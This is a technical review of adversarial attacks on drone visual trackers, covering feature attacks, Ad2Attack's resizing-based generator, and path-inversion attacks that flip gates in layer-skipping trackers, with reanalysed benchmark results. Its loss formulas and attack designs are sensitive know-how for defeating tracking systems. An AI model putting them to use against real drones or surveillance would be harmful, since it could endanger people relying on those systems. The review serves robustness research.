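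### Attacking the features

A feature attack pushes the values in an intermediate layer away from those of the clean image, without specifying what the tracker should then output. Chen, Yan and colleagues, in *One-shot Adversarial Attacks on Visual Tracking with Dual Attention*, included such a term in 2020. With $\varphi_j(z)$ as channel $j$ of the template's features and $z^*$ as the altered template, the attack minimizes

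$$L = -\sum_j \lVert \varphi_j(z^*) - \varphi_j(z)\rVert_2,$$

together with a second loss that lowers the scores of the best candidate boxes. The attack changes only the template, so it costs nothing in later frames. But the attacker has to act at the moment when someone selects the target, and can't use the attack on a tracker that is already running.

TAP (Transferable Adversarial Perturbations), from 2021, also maximizes the distance between clean and altered features. It relies on intermediate features being similar across networks, even networks that perform different tasks, so a perturbation that disrupts one network's features should disrupt another's. Jia, Li and colleagues applied TAP to Siamese trackers on aerial video in *A Pluggable Solution For Robust UAV Tracking Against Attacks*. Their results appear below.

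### The older attacks on a layer-skipping tracker

Liang, Wu and colleagues (*When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, 2026) retrained several older attacks on AVTrack, Wu and colleagues' layer-skipping tracker, and ran them on six aerial benchmarks. They used the results as a baseline for their own attack, which changes which layers AVTrack runs. The scores and speeds below are for DTB70.

| Condition | Precision | Success score | Frames per second |
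|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.3 | 65.0 | 79.5 |
| Random noise | 82.3 | 61.8 | not given |
| CSA | 71.2 | 47.6 | 17.0 |
| FGSM | 53.3 | 34.7 | 11.2 |
| Universal perturbation | 48.2 | 35.8 | 11.4 |
| RTAA | 19.0 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The four attacks have a budget of 3.1 percent of the pixel range, or about 8 out of 255. Random noise lowers precision by only 1.1 to 5.8 points across the six benchmarks, while RTAA lowers it by 49 to 65. Liang and colleagues list no budget for the noise, so its size may not exactly match that of the attacks.

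The speeds are harder to interpret because the paper lists four RTX 4090 cards for training but doesn't specify the hardware used to measure speed. AVTrack's 79.5 frames per second without an attack is less than a third of what Wu and colleagues measured on an old Titan X, so only the differences within the table mean much. Judging by these differences, CSA added about 46 milliseconds to each frame, FGSM 77 and RTAA 205. If an attacker held back each frame until RTAA had finished, the tracker would receive fewer than five frames per second, and the target would move much further between frames.

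The figure of 11.4 frames per second for the universal perturbation looks wrong. Adding a stored pattern to an image should take almost no time, and in tests by Jia, Ma and colleagues it slowed the tracker by only about 1 percent. Here it took nearly as long as FGSM, probably because the implementation was doing extra work in every frame. The figure therefore doesn't show that universal perturbations are too slow for real-time attacks.

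CSA's weak result also needs explaining, because a trained generator shouldn't do less damage than a single gradient step. UEN's results on Siamese trackers show that generators can be much stronger than FGSM. CSA's loss compares separate target and background scores, but AVTrack produces one score map, so Liang and colleagues must have adapted the loss. A poor adaptation could account for part of the difference.

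The same comparison includes UAV123 at both 30 and 10 frames per second, which gives a first indication of whether larger movement between frames helps an attacker. The results show no sign of a general effect. At the lower frame rate, the loss in AVTrack's clean precision rose from 28 to 33 percent under FGSM and from 13 to 16 percent under CSA, but fell from 68 to 59 percent under RTAA and from 36 to 31 percent under the universal perturbation. RTAA starts from the previous frame's perturbation, which may fit less well when the picture has changed more. The 10-frame-per-second version also has only a third as many frames, so the frames before the tracker fails make up a larger share of each video.

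### Why CSA barely affects SiamAPN

Jia, Li and colleagues attacked three Siamese trackers to test a network that cleans the images. The table uses their results without that network and shows what percentage of its precision on unattacked images each tracker kept under attack. SiamAPN is the only lightweight tracker of the three. SiamMask is a general-purpose tracker that adds an output for the target's outline to the SiamRPN design.

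| Attack | Tracker | UAVTrack112 | UAV123 | UAVDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | SiamRPN++ | 49.4 | 55.7 | 55.1 |
| CSA | SiamMask | 41.2 | 56.3 | 41.3 |
| CSA | SiamAPN | 93.8 | 93.7 | 96.0 |
| SPARK | SiamRPN++ | 49.7 | 73.2 | 37.4 |
| SPARK | SiamMask | 38.3 | 61.3 | 22.7 |
| SPARK | SiamAPN | 29.6 | 44.1 | 22.7 |
| TAP | SiamRPN++ | 66.6 | 60.6 | 61.3 |
| TAP | SiamMask | 68.1 | 68.1 | 59.7 |
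| TAP | SiamAPN | 37.8 | 44.1 | 32.6 |

SiamAPN is extremely robust to CSA, but under SPARK it does worse than SiamRPN++ on every benchmark. The likely reason is the attacker's access to the tracker. Yan and colleagues trained their CSA generator on SiamRPN++. Jia, Li and colleagues don't name the tracker they used to train theirs, but their results are consistent with the same choice. SiamMask, a close relative of SiamRPN++ with the same input sizes, suffers at least as much on two of the three benchmarks. Noise tailored to SiamRPN++ has much less effect on SiamAPN, which has an AlexNet backbone, its own way of proposing anchors and a search region of 287 pixels instead of 255.

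SPARK computes its derivatives during the attack, so it can adapt to the tracker under attack. The paper doesn't state that the derivatives came from each tracker being tested, but the size of the damage makes this very likely. When Jia, Ma and colleagues transferred SPARK perturbations from another tracker to SiamRPN++, its success score on OTB100 fell by only 6.6 points, compared with 17 to 39 points in the aerial tests.

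SiamAPN's 94 to 96 percent therefore measures how poorly one generator transfers. A CSA generator trained on SiamAPN could do far more damage, but the comparison doesn't include one. Precision also doesn't capture the full effect. On UAVDT, SiamAPN kept 96 percent of its precision under CSA but only 77 percent of its success score. The boxes stayed near the target but fit it less closely, as CSA's shrinking term would cause them to.

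The TAP rows are harder to interpret. Jia, Li and colleagues ran TAP as an offline attack, by which they mean that a generator trained in advance produces the noise in one step. They don't say which network the generator was trained on, so the attack could be white-box for one of the trackers or a transfer to all three. Perhaps the generator was trained on an image classifier whose features happen to be closer to AlexNet's than to ResNet-50's. That would explain SiamAPN's large losses even if it isn't a weaker tracker in general.

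How much precision a tracker loses also depends on the benchmark. Under SPARK, SiamRPN++ kept 73 percent of its precision on UAV123 but 37 percent on UAVDT. This gap is wider than the gap between SiamRPN++ and SiamAPN on any of the three benchmarks.

The results by Jia, Ma and colleagues support the explanation based on access. For the transfer tests in the last column of their table, they dropped the step that reduces each derivative to its sign and added weakened perturbations from earlier frames. SiamCAR, another Siamese tracker, kept 37 percent of its success score. DiMP and TransT, whose designs differ more, kept just over 80 percent, and RT-MDNet, which updates its network during the video, kept 91 percent. An attacker who doesn't know which tracker a drone uses would thus do best if that tracker were similar in design to a public one.

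### Are lightweight trackers easier to fool?

Chen, Fu and colleagues concluded that trackers with more parameters resist attacks better. They ran the same attacks on three trackers from one family and retrained UEN for each. These are the trackers' success scores on UAV123, in percent.

| Tracker and backbone | Clean | FGSM | BIM | UEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN, AlexNet | 58.6 | 45.7 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
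| SiamRPN++, MobileNet | 61.0 | 42.3 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| SiamRPN++, ResNet-50 | 61.2 | 51.4 | 27.5 | 7.0 |

The version with ResNet-50 holds up best in every column, but its lead is 19 points under BIM and only 5 to 6 points under UEN. RTAA brought SiamRPN++ with a ResNet backbone down to 4.3 percent, with a smaller budget than UEN's, so a better attack may be enough to defeat a larger network. At these scores, the remaining differences would not matter in practice for a drone.

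Transfer tests show no consistent relationship between a tracker's size and its vulnerability. On UAV123, Jia, Ma and colleagues found that the MobileNet version of SiamRPN++ was the most vulnerable to perturbations from the ResNet version. Its success score fell from 60.2 to 28.8 percent, while the AlexNet version's fell from 57.9 to 47.6. (Most of their figures for another benchmark, LaSOT, are identical to those for UAV123, apparently through a copying error, but the paper's text confirms the UAV123 figures given here.) Random noise alone lowered the MobileNet version's score by 7 points and the AlexNet version's by less than 1. But when Chen, Fu and colleagues transferred UEN's perturbations on OTB100, the MobileNet version lost the least of the three versions.

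SiamAPN's drop in performance under SPARK is the best evidence that a tracker made for drones is more fragile than a heavier one. But the two trackers also have different backbones, outputs and input sizes, and possibly different training data. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to train small and large versions of one tracker on the same videos, then attack each with full access, the same budget and enough iterations that more would not help.

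AVTrack appears to be a counterexample. Under RTAA it kept 31 percent of its success score on UAV123, while the much heavier SiamRPN++ kept 7 percent. The two results come from different teams, which used attack budgets of about 8 for AVTrack and 10 for SiamRPN++. TransT, the other transformer-based tracker tested, kept 25 percent, so architecture may matter more than size. RTAA predates these transformer trackers and may also be poorly suited to attacking them. The attack that Liang and colleagues designed for layer-skipping trackers left AVTrack with 11 percent of its success score on the same benchmark, despite using a smaller budget than RTAA.

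## An attack hidden in image resizing

A tracker resizes every search region to a fixed size before processing it. *Ad2Attack* (Fu et al., 2022) misleads drone trackers by adding an extra round of resizing. It shrinks the search region, which discards detail, then enlarges it again with a super-resolution network trained to fill in detail that looks natural but makes the tracker lose its target.

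CSA, the earlier generator by Yan and colleagues, also produces its perturbation in one pass, but from a full-resolution image. Fu and colleagues considered that too slow for a drone. Halving an image's width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels, so a network that starts from the smaller image does less computation.

### Shrinking and rebuilding the search region

The attack first shrinks the search region by a factor of $2^n$ in each direction, where $n$ is the number of pyramid levels. Each level then doubles the image's size in two parallel branches. One branch enlarges the image by interpolation, which gives a blurry result. The other computes features from the small image and turns them into a second image, called the residual. Adding the residual to the blurry image both restores some detail and inserts the adversarial change. The sum is the input to the next level.

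The number of levels depends on how much of the frame the search region covered in the previous frame:

$$n = \left\lfloor \sqrt{255 \cdot \frac{h_s w_s}{HW}} \right\rfloor.$$

Here $h_s$ and $w_s$ are the height and width of the search region in camera pixels, $H$ and $W$ are those of the whole frame, and the brackets mean rounding down. The rule is meant to shrink small targets less, because rebuilding them from too few pixels would leave visible flaws. The table applies the rule to square targets in a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, using the search region sizes from the section on small targets.

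| Target width | Search region width | Before rounding | Levels | Width of the shrunken image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48 | 0.80 | 0 | 255 |
| 16 | 64 | 1.06 | 1 | 128 |
| 50 | 201 | 3.34 | 3 | 32 |
| 100 | 402 | 6.69 | 6 | 4 |

The lowest and highest numbers of levels in the table are both odd. With zero levels, the attack would neither shrink the image nor add a residual, so it would leave the smallest targets unchanged. In a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame, this would apply to every target narrower than about 22 pixels. With six levels, the network would have to rebuild the whole search region from an image 4 pixels wide, which is impossible.

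The program probably limits the number of levels. Sihang Li, a co-author of the paper, doesn't mention the levels or a minimum in the README of the released code. If $h_s$ and $w_s$ were the dimensions of the target's box instead, the 100-pixel target would get a sensible single level, but every target narrower than about 60 pixels would get none. An attack that skipped so many drone targets could hardly have caused the losses reported below.

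### Three losses for two output maps

The network learns from the sum of three losses. Two of them act on the tracker's output maps, and the third keeps the image close to the original.

The score-reversal loss acts on the classification map. Let $T$ be the positions that the tracker considers target on the clean image and $B$ those it considers background. $P_t$ and $P_b$ are the probabilities of target and background, with $a$ for the attacked image and $c$ for the clean one:

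$$L_{\text{score}} = \frac{\phi}{N}\Big[\sum_{T}\big(P_t^a - P_t^c\big) + \sum_{B}\big(P_b^a - P_b^c\big)\Big].$$

Training lowers this value, so the first sum suppresses the peak at the target. The second sum lowers the background probability at background positions, which raises the target probability there because the two probabilities at each position add up to 1. If the background probability for a patch of road falls from 90 percent to 40 percent, its target probability rises from 10 percent to 60 percent.

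The paper's text below the formula describes the second term as increasing the background probability, but the formula does the opposite. The formula fits the loss's name and stated purpose better. The definition of $B$ is also wrong, because it selects positions where $P_b^c$ is below a negative threshold, and a probability can't be negative. If the program followed that definition, $B$ would be empty and the loss would only suppress the target.

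The box-drift loss acts on the regression map, at the positions in $T$:

$$L_{\text{drift}} = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_T \max(R_w + R_h,\,-5) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_T \min(R_x^2 + R_y^2,\,10).$$

The first term shrinks the box, as in CSA. In SiamRPN++, $R_w$ and $R_h$ are logarithms of the box's width and height relative to its anchor, so a sum of −5 means the box has 0.7 percent of the anchor's area. A square box with a 64-pixel anchor would be about 5 pixels wide.

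The second term, which CSA lacks, pushes the box's center away from its anchor. It rewards distance in any direction, so the attacker can't steer the drone along a chosen path, as SPARK allows. The limit of 10 allows a shift of about 3.2 anchor widths, or 202 pixels for a 64-pixel anchor. The search region extends only 127 pixels from its center to its edge, so the limit hardly restrains the drift.

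The visibility loss is the total difference between the attacked image $S^a$ and the clean image $S^c$:

$$L_2 = \frac{\gamma}{N}\,\lVert S^a - S^c\rVert_2.$$

Fu and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 700$ to bring the losses to a similar size. The visibility loss discourages large changes overall but sets no fixed limit on them. For example, changing every pixel value by 2 adds the same penalty as changing 1 percent of the values by 20. The paper gives no figures for how much the attacked images differ from the originals, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of attacks limited to a change of 8 or 10.

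### Seven trackers on three benchmarks

Fu and colleagues trained the network on GOT-10k, using SiamRPN++ as the tracker to fool, and tested it on UAV123, UAVDT and UAVTrack112. The table shows averages over the three benchmarks, in percent.

| Tracker | Precision, clean | Precision, attacked | Success, clean | Success, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 78.4 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 35.4 |
| SiamMask | 79.3 | 49.5 | 59.6 | 33.4 |
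| SiamAPN++ | 76.5 | 47.2 | 57.2 | 21.9 |
| SiamAPN | 76.3 | 40.9 | 56.9 | 17.3 |
| HiFT | 72.3 | 39.1 | 54.3 | 26.3 |
| SiamGAT | 79.5 | 33.8 | 61.1 | 18.5 |
| SiamCAR | 79.6 | 30.6 | 60.5 | 12.3 |

Fu and colleagues swap the two definitions in their section on metrics, tying precision to IoU and the success rate to the distance between centers. The mistake seems to affect only the text. Jia, Li and colleagues define both metrics correctly, and their averages for SiamAPN on clean video from the same benchmarks, 76.2 percent for precision and 56.9 percent for success rate, match the table almost exactly.

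SiamRPN++, the tracker used in training, lost the least performance, although a perturbation normally does less damage after transfer to another tracker. A more robust backbone can't fully explain this, since SiamCAR also uses ResNet-50 and lost the most. Fu and colleagues point to how SiamCAR chooses the target's center. It combines the classification map with a map of how central each position is, and their loss functions happen to work directly against this method.

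The two trackers with preset anchors, SiamRPN++ and SiamMask, kept the largest shares of their success scores, while SiamCAR and SiamGAT, which use no anchors, were among the three that kept the least. Perhaps several anchors at each position give a tracker more chances to keep a usable box. The team may also have trained separate networks for some trackers. The paper mentions training only for SiamRPN++, but Li's README covers SiamAPN and lists versions of the attack for four other trackers as still to come.

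### What causes the damage

An ablation test removes parts of a system to measure what each contributes. One such test, using SiamAPN on UAVDT, shows how much of the damage comes from resizing alone.

| Images given to SiamAPN | Precision | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Shrunk, then enlarged by interpolation | 69.4 | 50.3 |
| Attack without the RSE module | 66.4 | 40.6 |
| Full attack | 42.2 | 17.0 |

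Resizing without adversarial changes lowered precision by only 1.6 points, so blur doesn't explain the tracker's failure. The small loss also suggests that most images went through few levels. At three levels, a target that fills a quarter of the search region's width would be 8 pixels wide in the shrunken image, and interpolation alone couldn't restore it.

Nearly all of the remaining effect depends on the RSE (residual spatial enhancement) module. This part of the feature branch gives more weight to important positions in the image to concentrate the residual on the target. Without it, the attack lowered precision by 4.6 points instead of 28.8. The success score still dropped by 11 points, so this weaker version mostly distorted the boxes and less often moved them off the target.

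The ablation doesn't test the losses separately, so it can't show whether score reversal or box drift does more harm. It also omits a full-resolution version of the attack, so it doesn't test whether resizing, which reduces the computation, also makes the attack more effective or harder to see.

### Speed on a Jetson

Fu and colleagues also ran the attack against SiamAPN on a Jetson AGX Xavier. In three test videos, the IoU collapsed and the tracker soon lost its target. They report that the attack ran at 72 frames per second and slowed the tracker only slightly.

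The figure of 72 frames per second most likely refers to the attack alone, because Wu and colleagues measured only 35.2 frames per second for SiamAPN on the same type of board. At these rates, the attack takes about 14 milliseconds per frame and the tracker takes 28. Running one after the other, they would take 42 milliseconds, which is about 24 frames per second. The tracker would lose about a third of its speed and could not keep up with a camera running at 30 frames per second. Running the attack on a separate processor would avoid some of that delay, but the attacker would still need access to the search region inside the tracking software.

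Jia, Li and colleagues later attacked SiamRPN++ on a drone with the same board. The targets were a runner and a scooter rider, and the IoU dropped to zero for both. These tests confirm that the attack works outside the benchmarks, but a handful of videos is too few to estimate how often it succeeds.

### Later reruns

Two teams have since rerun Ad2Attack on aerial benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of its clean performance that each tracker kept under attack, averaged over UAV123, UAVDT and UAVTrack112.

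| Tracker | Tested by | Precision kept | Success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | Fu and colleagues | 67 | 61 |
| SiamRPN++ | Jia, Li and colleagues | 66 | 58 |
| SiamMask | Fu and colleagues | 62 | 56 |
| SiamMask | Jia, Li and colleagues | 67 | 52 |
| SiamAPN | Fu and colleagues | 54 | 30 |
| SiamAPN | Jia, Li and colleagues | 37 | 22 |
| AVTrack | Liang and colleagues | 89 | 81 |

The rerun largely reproduced the results for SiamRPN++ and SiamMask, and SiamAPN did even worse than in 2022. By contrast, SiamAPN kept 94 to 96 percent of its precision under CSA in the same comparison. If both teams trained their generators only on SiamRPN++, Ad2Attack transfers to SiamAPN far better than CSA does. But the trained network in the released code comes with test code for SiamAPN. If the original team trained that network on SiamAPN, and Jia, Li and colleagues used it, the comparison would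 be weak evidence of transfer.

The attack was less effective against AVTrack, a tracker that skips layers. Even after Liang and colleagues retrained the attack for it, precision on DTB70 fell only from 84.3 to 71.9 percent and the success score from 65.0 to 48.4. The effect was weakest on UAV123, where precision fell from 84.8 to 78.5 percent. Random noise lowered it to 82.7 percent, so the trained network lowered precision only about 4 points more than noise did.

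As with CSA, the most likely reason is that the losses don't fit AVTrack's single score map. They don't fit its other two maps either. The offset map only refines the position within one grid cell, so a loss that changes the offsets can't move the box far. The box sizes aren't logarithms relative to an anchor, so the limit of −5 has no equivalent. Liang and colleagues don't describe how they adapted the losses. CSA left AVTrack with almost the same scores on DTB70, 71.2 and 47.6 percent.

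A limit on the perturbation may also have contributed. Liang and colleagues list a limit of 3.1 percent of the pixel range (8 out of 255) for Ad2Attack, while the original attack has none. They also write that they kept each attack's original settings, which is hard to reconcile with that limit. Shrinking and enlarging an image can change pixels along sharp edges by more than 8, so enforcing the limit would undo part of the rebuilding. However, RTAA reduced AVTrack's precision on DTB70 to 19.0 percent under the same limit. Changes of up to 8 are therefore enough to defeat AVTrack, and its good scores under Ad2Attack don't show that it is robust.

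Ad2Attack was at least faster than the other older attacks in that comparison. It slowed AVTrack from 79.5 to 49.7 frames per second, adding 7.5 milliseconds per frame, compared with 46 for CSA.

### A stronger version, and attacks on half the frames

In 2024, Jia, Li and Yuan trained a stronger variant of Ad2Attack to test a purifier, a network that cleans images before tracking (*A Robust UAV Tracking Solution in the Adversarial Environment*). They kept Ad2Attack's losses but replaced its pyramid with a U-Net. A U-Net also shrinks and enlarges its input, but it passes fine detail from each shrinking step directly to the matching enlarging step, so it doesn't have to work from an image that has already lost detail.

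The variant left SiamRPN++ with 26 to 39 percent of its clean precision, while the original left it with 63 to 71 percent, so the 2022 results are a poor guide to how much damage these losses can do. But Jia, Li and Yuan don't report how visible the changes are, so some of the U-Net's strength may come from larger perturbations.

They also attacked only half of each video's frames, in one or two continuous periods. The table shows the percentage of its clean precision that SiamRPN++ kept.

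| Attack | Frames attacked | UAVTrack112 | UAV123 | UAVDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad2Attack | All | 63.2 | 65.7 | 70.5 |
| Ad2Attack | Half, one period | 82.0 | 80.9 | 86.2 |
| Ad2Attack | Half, two periods | 79.5 | 77.6 | 84.4 |
| U-Net variant | All | 26.5 | 38.7 | 29.4 |
| U-Net variant | Half, one period | 53.7 | 59.9 | 44.8 |
| U-Net variant | Half, two periods | 46.7 | 58.2 | 40.6 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of whether the tracker recovers once the attack stops, assuming it does as badly in the attacked half of a video as when every frame is attacked. On UAVDT, the tracker would then keep 29.4 percent of its normal precision in the half attacked by the U-Net variant. To average 44.8 percent over the whole video, it must have kept only about 60 percent in the unattacked half. The same calculation gives about 81 percent for the other two benchmarks. For the original Ad2Attack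 with one period, it gives 96 to 102 percent, which means almost no lasting harm.

The estimate probably understates the lasting damage. Errors build up during a long attack, so the tracker should do somewhat better during a shorter one, which means more of the loss must come from the unattacked frames. The timing of the attack also matters, but Jia, Li and Yuan don't specify when the attack periods began. If an attack covers the second half of a video, no clean frames follow to show whether the tracker recovers.

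Two periods did more damage than one in all six comparisons, although the number of attacked frames was the same. This is probably because each new period gives the attack another chance to push the target out of the search region, after which the tracker may fail on clean frames too. The attack by Chen, Yan and colleagues alters even less of the video, changing only the template in the first frame. The U-Net variant can start at any point in the flight, but it has to keep running until the tracker has lost its target.

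## Attacks that change which layers the tracker runs

Liang and colleagues designed an attack, Adversarial Path-Inversion, that reverses a layer-skipping tracker's decisions about which layers to run. It did more damage to AVTrack than any of the older attacks they tried. Other attacks force layer-skipping networks to do more work, which uses more time and battery power.

### How a gate decides

In AVTrack, the gate before a layer takes one number from each token and combines these numbers into a weighted sum $\ell$. It converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1,

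$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}},$$

and compares the score with a threshold $\beta$, which Wu and colleagues place between 0.5 and 1. Let $x$ be the features that reach the layer and $B(x)$ the layer's output. The gate $g$ is a step function, and it determines which features $\Phi$ reach the next layer:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(x)>\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \Phi(x)=g(x)\,B(x)+\big(1-g(x)\big)\,x.$$

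With a threshold of 0.7, a score of 0.70001 makes the layer run. At 0.69999, the features skip it unchanged.

SGLATrack and LGTrack score several candidate layers and run only the highest-scoring one, so the selected layer changes where the top two scores tie rather than at a threshold.

### The jump at the threshold

Take features $x_0$ whose score is exactly $\beta$, and two points at a distance $h$ from $x_0$, one on each side of the threshold. As $h$ shrinks, the outputs at these points approach $B(x_0)$ and $x_0$, so the gap between them approaches

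$$D = \lVert B(x_0)-x_0\rVert.$$

This gap is zero only if the layer would have left the features unchanged. The ratio of output change to input change is about $D/2h$, which grows without limit as $h$ shrinks. An arbitrarily small input change at the threshold can therefore change the output by a fixed amount. Liang and colleagues call this a Lipschitz singularity, after the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest such ratio for a function.

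The argument is correct, but it applies to every step function, including the one in trackers without gates. These trackers put the box at the highest score in the map, so when two peaks are equally high, a tiny change can move the box from one to the other.

Security depends on how far real frames lie from the threshold and how much harm a flipped gate does. An attack can flip a gate only if it can move $\ell$ past its threshold value within the perturbation budget. Random noise has only a small effect on AVTrack's precision, so either it flips few gates or most of those flips do little harm. An attack has to push the gates much harder than random noise does.

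### How the attack reverses the gates

Like CSA, the path-inversion attack uses a trained generator. One branch processes the search region, and another processes a learned noise pattern. A focusing module then picks out the most important parts of the image, keeping the full signal there and only half of the noise elsewhere. A decoder turns the result into a change to each pixel of the search region and leaves the template unaltered.

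The decoder's last step limits every change to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 6.4 out of 255, slightly below the budget of most of the older attacks.

Liang and colleagues trained the generator on LaSOT, a collection of general videos, in segments of nine frames, and kept the tracker's weights fixed. The loss that reverses the gates is

$$L_{\text{path}}=\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_{t,k}\,\ell^{\text{adv}}_{t,k},$$

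where $T$ is the number of frames, $K$ the number of gates and $\ell^{\text{adv}}$ the weighted sum in a gate on the attacked frame. The factor $\eta$ is 1 if the layer runs on the clean frame and −1 if it doesn't. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the scores of running layers down and those of skipped layers up.

The formula doesn't quite fit AVTrack's gates because it takes $\eta$ from the sign of $\ell$ on the clean frame, which changes at $p = 0.5$, below AVTrack's threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a layer with a score of 0.6 doesn't run, but the formula treats it as running and pushes its score further down. The loss also has no lower limit, so pushing an already flipped gate further can reduce the loss as much as flipping another one.

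Three more losses complete the objective:

- The response loss, with a weight of 10,000, flattens the tracker's score map so that the target no longer stands out.
- The feature loss, with a weight of 1, lowers the cosine similarity between the tracker's features on the clean and attacked search regions.
- The reconstruction loss, also with a weight of 1, keeps the attacked image close to the original.

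The path loss has a weight of 2. The response and feature losses could damage tracking even if no gate flipped, so a large drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that flipped gates caused it.

### Results on three trackers

On DTB70, path inversion reduced AVTrack's precision from 84.3 to 16.1 percent and its success score from 65.0 to 8.2 percent. It slowed AVTrack from 79.5 to 62.5 frames per second, adding only about 3.4 milliseconds per frame. RTAA did almost as much damage on DTB70 but was far slower. On UAV123, path inversion did much more damage than RTAA and left AVTrack with a success score of 7.5 percent.

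ICAttack, a 2026 attack on trackers that combine ordinary and thermal video, is a closer comparison. It inspired parts of the new generator and had the same budget, but it doesn't target gates. It left AVTrack with a success score of 30.3 percent on DTB70.

Liang and colleagues also attacked SGLATrack and LGTrack. The table shows averages over six aerial benchmarks, in percent.

| Tracker | Precision, clean | Precision, attacked | Success, clean | Success, attacked |
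|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVTrack | 83.5 | 15.9 | 64.5 | 8.6 |
| SGLATrack | 83.0 | 18.0 | 64.5 | 14.3 |
| LGTrack | 83.1 | 44.0 | 64.1 | 34.7 |

On DTB70, SGLATrack's success score fell from 65.1 to 8.9 percent, and LGTrack's from 65.1 to 37.6. The paper gives two reasons why LGTrack's score fell less: it was a stronger tracker to begin with, and it routes features through only three optional layers, 30 percent of the number in AVTrack. The first reason doesn't fit the table, where the two trackers' scores without an attack are almost equal. The number of layers is also uncertain, because Zhou and colleagues describe four candidate layers in LGTrack.

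SGLATrack's results are harder to explain this way, because the attack can change only which one of its last six layers runs. When Xue and colleagues always ran the seventh layer, the success score on UAV123 was only 1.5 points lower than with normal selection. The attack lowered it by 52.6 points, from 66.9 to 14.3. Some of the other layers may be much worse choices than the seventh, but the response and feature losses probably caused much of the damage. LGTrack may have resisted these losses better because of its extra attention module or its training with partly hidden templates.

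### Swapping routes and frames

The best evidence that the gates matter comes from an experiment on AVTrack. To separate the effect of the route (the set of layers that run) from that of the frames, Liang and colleagues ran attacked frames on the route AVTrack used for clean frames, and clean frames on the route it used under attack. These are the success scores on DTB70, in percent.

| | Clean route | Attacked route |
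|---|---|---|
| Clean frames | 65.0 | 37.0 |
| Attacked frames | 50.4 | 8.2 |

The recovery ratio is the share of the damage that disappears when attacked frames go back to the clean route:

$$\frac{50.4-8.2}{65.0-8.2}=74\%.$$

The injection ratio is the share of the damage that the attacked route causes on clean frames:

$$\frac{65.0-37.0}{65.0-8.2}=49\%.$$

Across six benchmarks, the ratios average 81.5 and 40.8 percent. Liang and colleagues conclude from the recovery ratio that the changed route causes the overwhelming majority of the damage. But the two ratios add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't both be shares of the same total.

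On DTB70, the attacked route alone causes a loss of 28.0 points, and the altered pixels alone cause a loss of 14.6. Together they cause a loss of 56.8, so 14.2 points arise only from the combination. The recovery ratio includes all 14.2 in the route's share. On average over the six benchmarks, the route alone causes a loss of 22.8 points, the pixels alone 10.3, and the combination another 22.8.

A wrong route can therefore ruin tracking even on clean video. Although Xue and colleagues found that deep layers change the features little, they also found that cutting those layers out significantly reduced precision, so they designed SGLATrack to keep one of them.

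The experiment has no control with randomly chosen wrong routes, so it is unclear whether the attack finds especially harmful routes or whether any route with as many flipped gates would do the same harm.

### Which gates flip, and how soon tracking fails

AVTrack has ten gates, on layers 2 to 11 (counting from 0). The table shows how often the attack flipped them, in percent.

| Layers | DTB70 | UAV123 | UAVDT | VisDrone |
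|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 5–7 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 61.4 |
| 8–11 | 89.3 | 92.7 | 91.5 | 86.0 |

An attacker with full knowledge of the tracker can flip AVTrack's deep gates on most real frames with pixel changes of at most 6.4 out of 255. The early gates almost never flip, but the flip rate rises sharply at layer 6. Six or more gates flip together in over 90 percent of frames.

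Liang and colleagues explain the pattern as a cascade in which each flipped gate distorts the features that reach the next one. Ordinary layers can also amplify a perturbation, so earlier flips could contribute less to the pattern than this explanation implies. The paper doesn't separate flips that turn layers on from flips that turn them off, so it is unclear which kind is more common and whether the attack makes the tracker itself slower or faster.

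The team also measured how many frames passed before the IoU first fell below 0.5. The table shows the averages.

| Benchmark | No attack | Attack | Attacked frames, clean route |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTB70 | 176 | 25 | 145 |
| UAVDT | 598 | 75 | 472 |
| VisDrone | 744 | 71 | 564 |
| UAVTrack112 | 642 | 69 | 535 |

Restoring the clean route delays this failure by a factor of six to eight. But a tracker with an IoU below 0.5 may still be following its target. For a target 16 pixels wide, a sideways error of just over 5 pixels is enough to push IoU below 0.5.

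On UAV123, the attack needed an average of 95 frames (3.2 seconds of flight) at 30 frames per second and 48 frames (4.8 seconds) at 10 frames per second. There was more movement between frames at the lower rate, so the attack needed fewer frames, but the tracker lasted longer in real time.

Liang and colleagues also looked for a link between gate flips and later drops in IoU. The correlation was strongest two frames after the flips, at −0.11. It was stable but accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in IoU, perhaps partly because the number of flips hardly varies from frame to frame during the attack. The route swap is much stronger evidence of cause and effect.

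### Conflicting ablations and limited transfer

Liang and colleagues tested what each loss contributes by removing the losses one at a time and, in separate tests, cutting their weights to a tenth. The table shows AVTrack's success score on DTB70 in percent, so a higher number means a weaker attack. Under the full attack, the score was 8.2 percent in the main tests and 10.1 percent in the weight tests.

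| Loss | Weight cut to a tenth | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 65.6 | 35.9 |
| Response | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| Feature | 26.1 | 9.8 |
| Reconstruction | 22.7 | 13.8 |

Only the response loss behaves as expected. Cutting its weight to a tenth weakens the attack slightly, and removing it weakens the attack further. The path loss gives the strangest result. Without it, the attack does about as much damage as FGSM, but at a tenth of its weight the attack does none, and the score of 65.6 percent is slightly higher than AVTrack's clean score. The pattern is the same on UAVDT, where the score is 55.2 percent at a tenth of the weight and 31.5 percent without the loss.

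If the generator works without the path loss, adding a small amount of that loss shouldn't make it harmless. The most likely explanation is a failed training run or an unreported difference between the two sets of tests.

Removing the reconstruction loss weakened the attack on both datasets. This is also puzzling, because the loss only keeps the attacked image close to the original, so removing it should give the generator more freedom and make the attack stronger.

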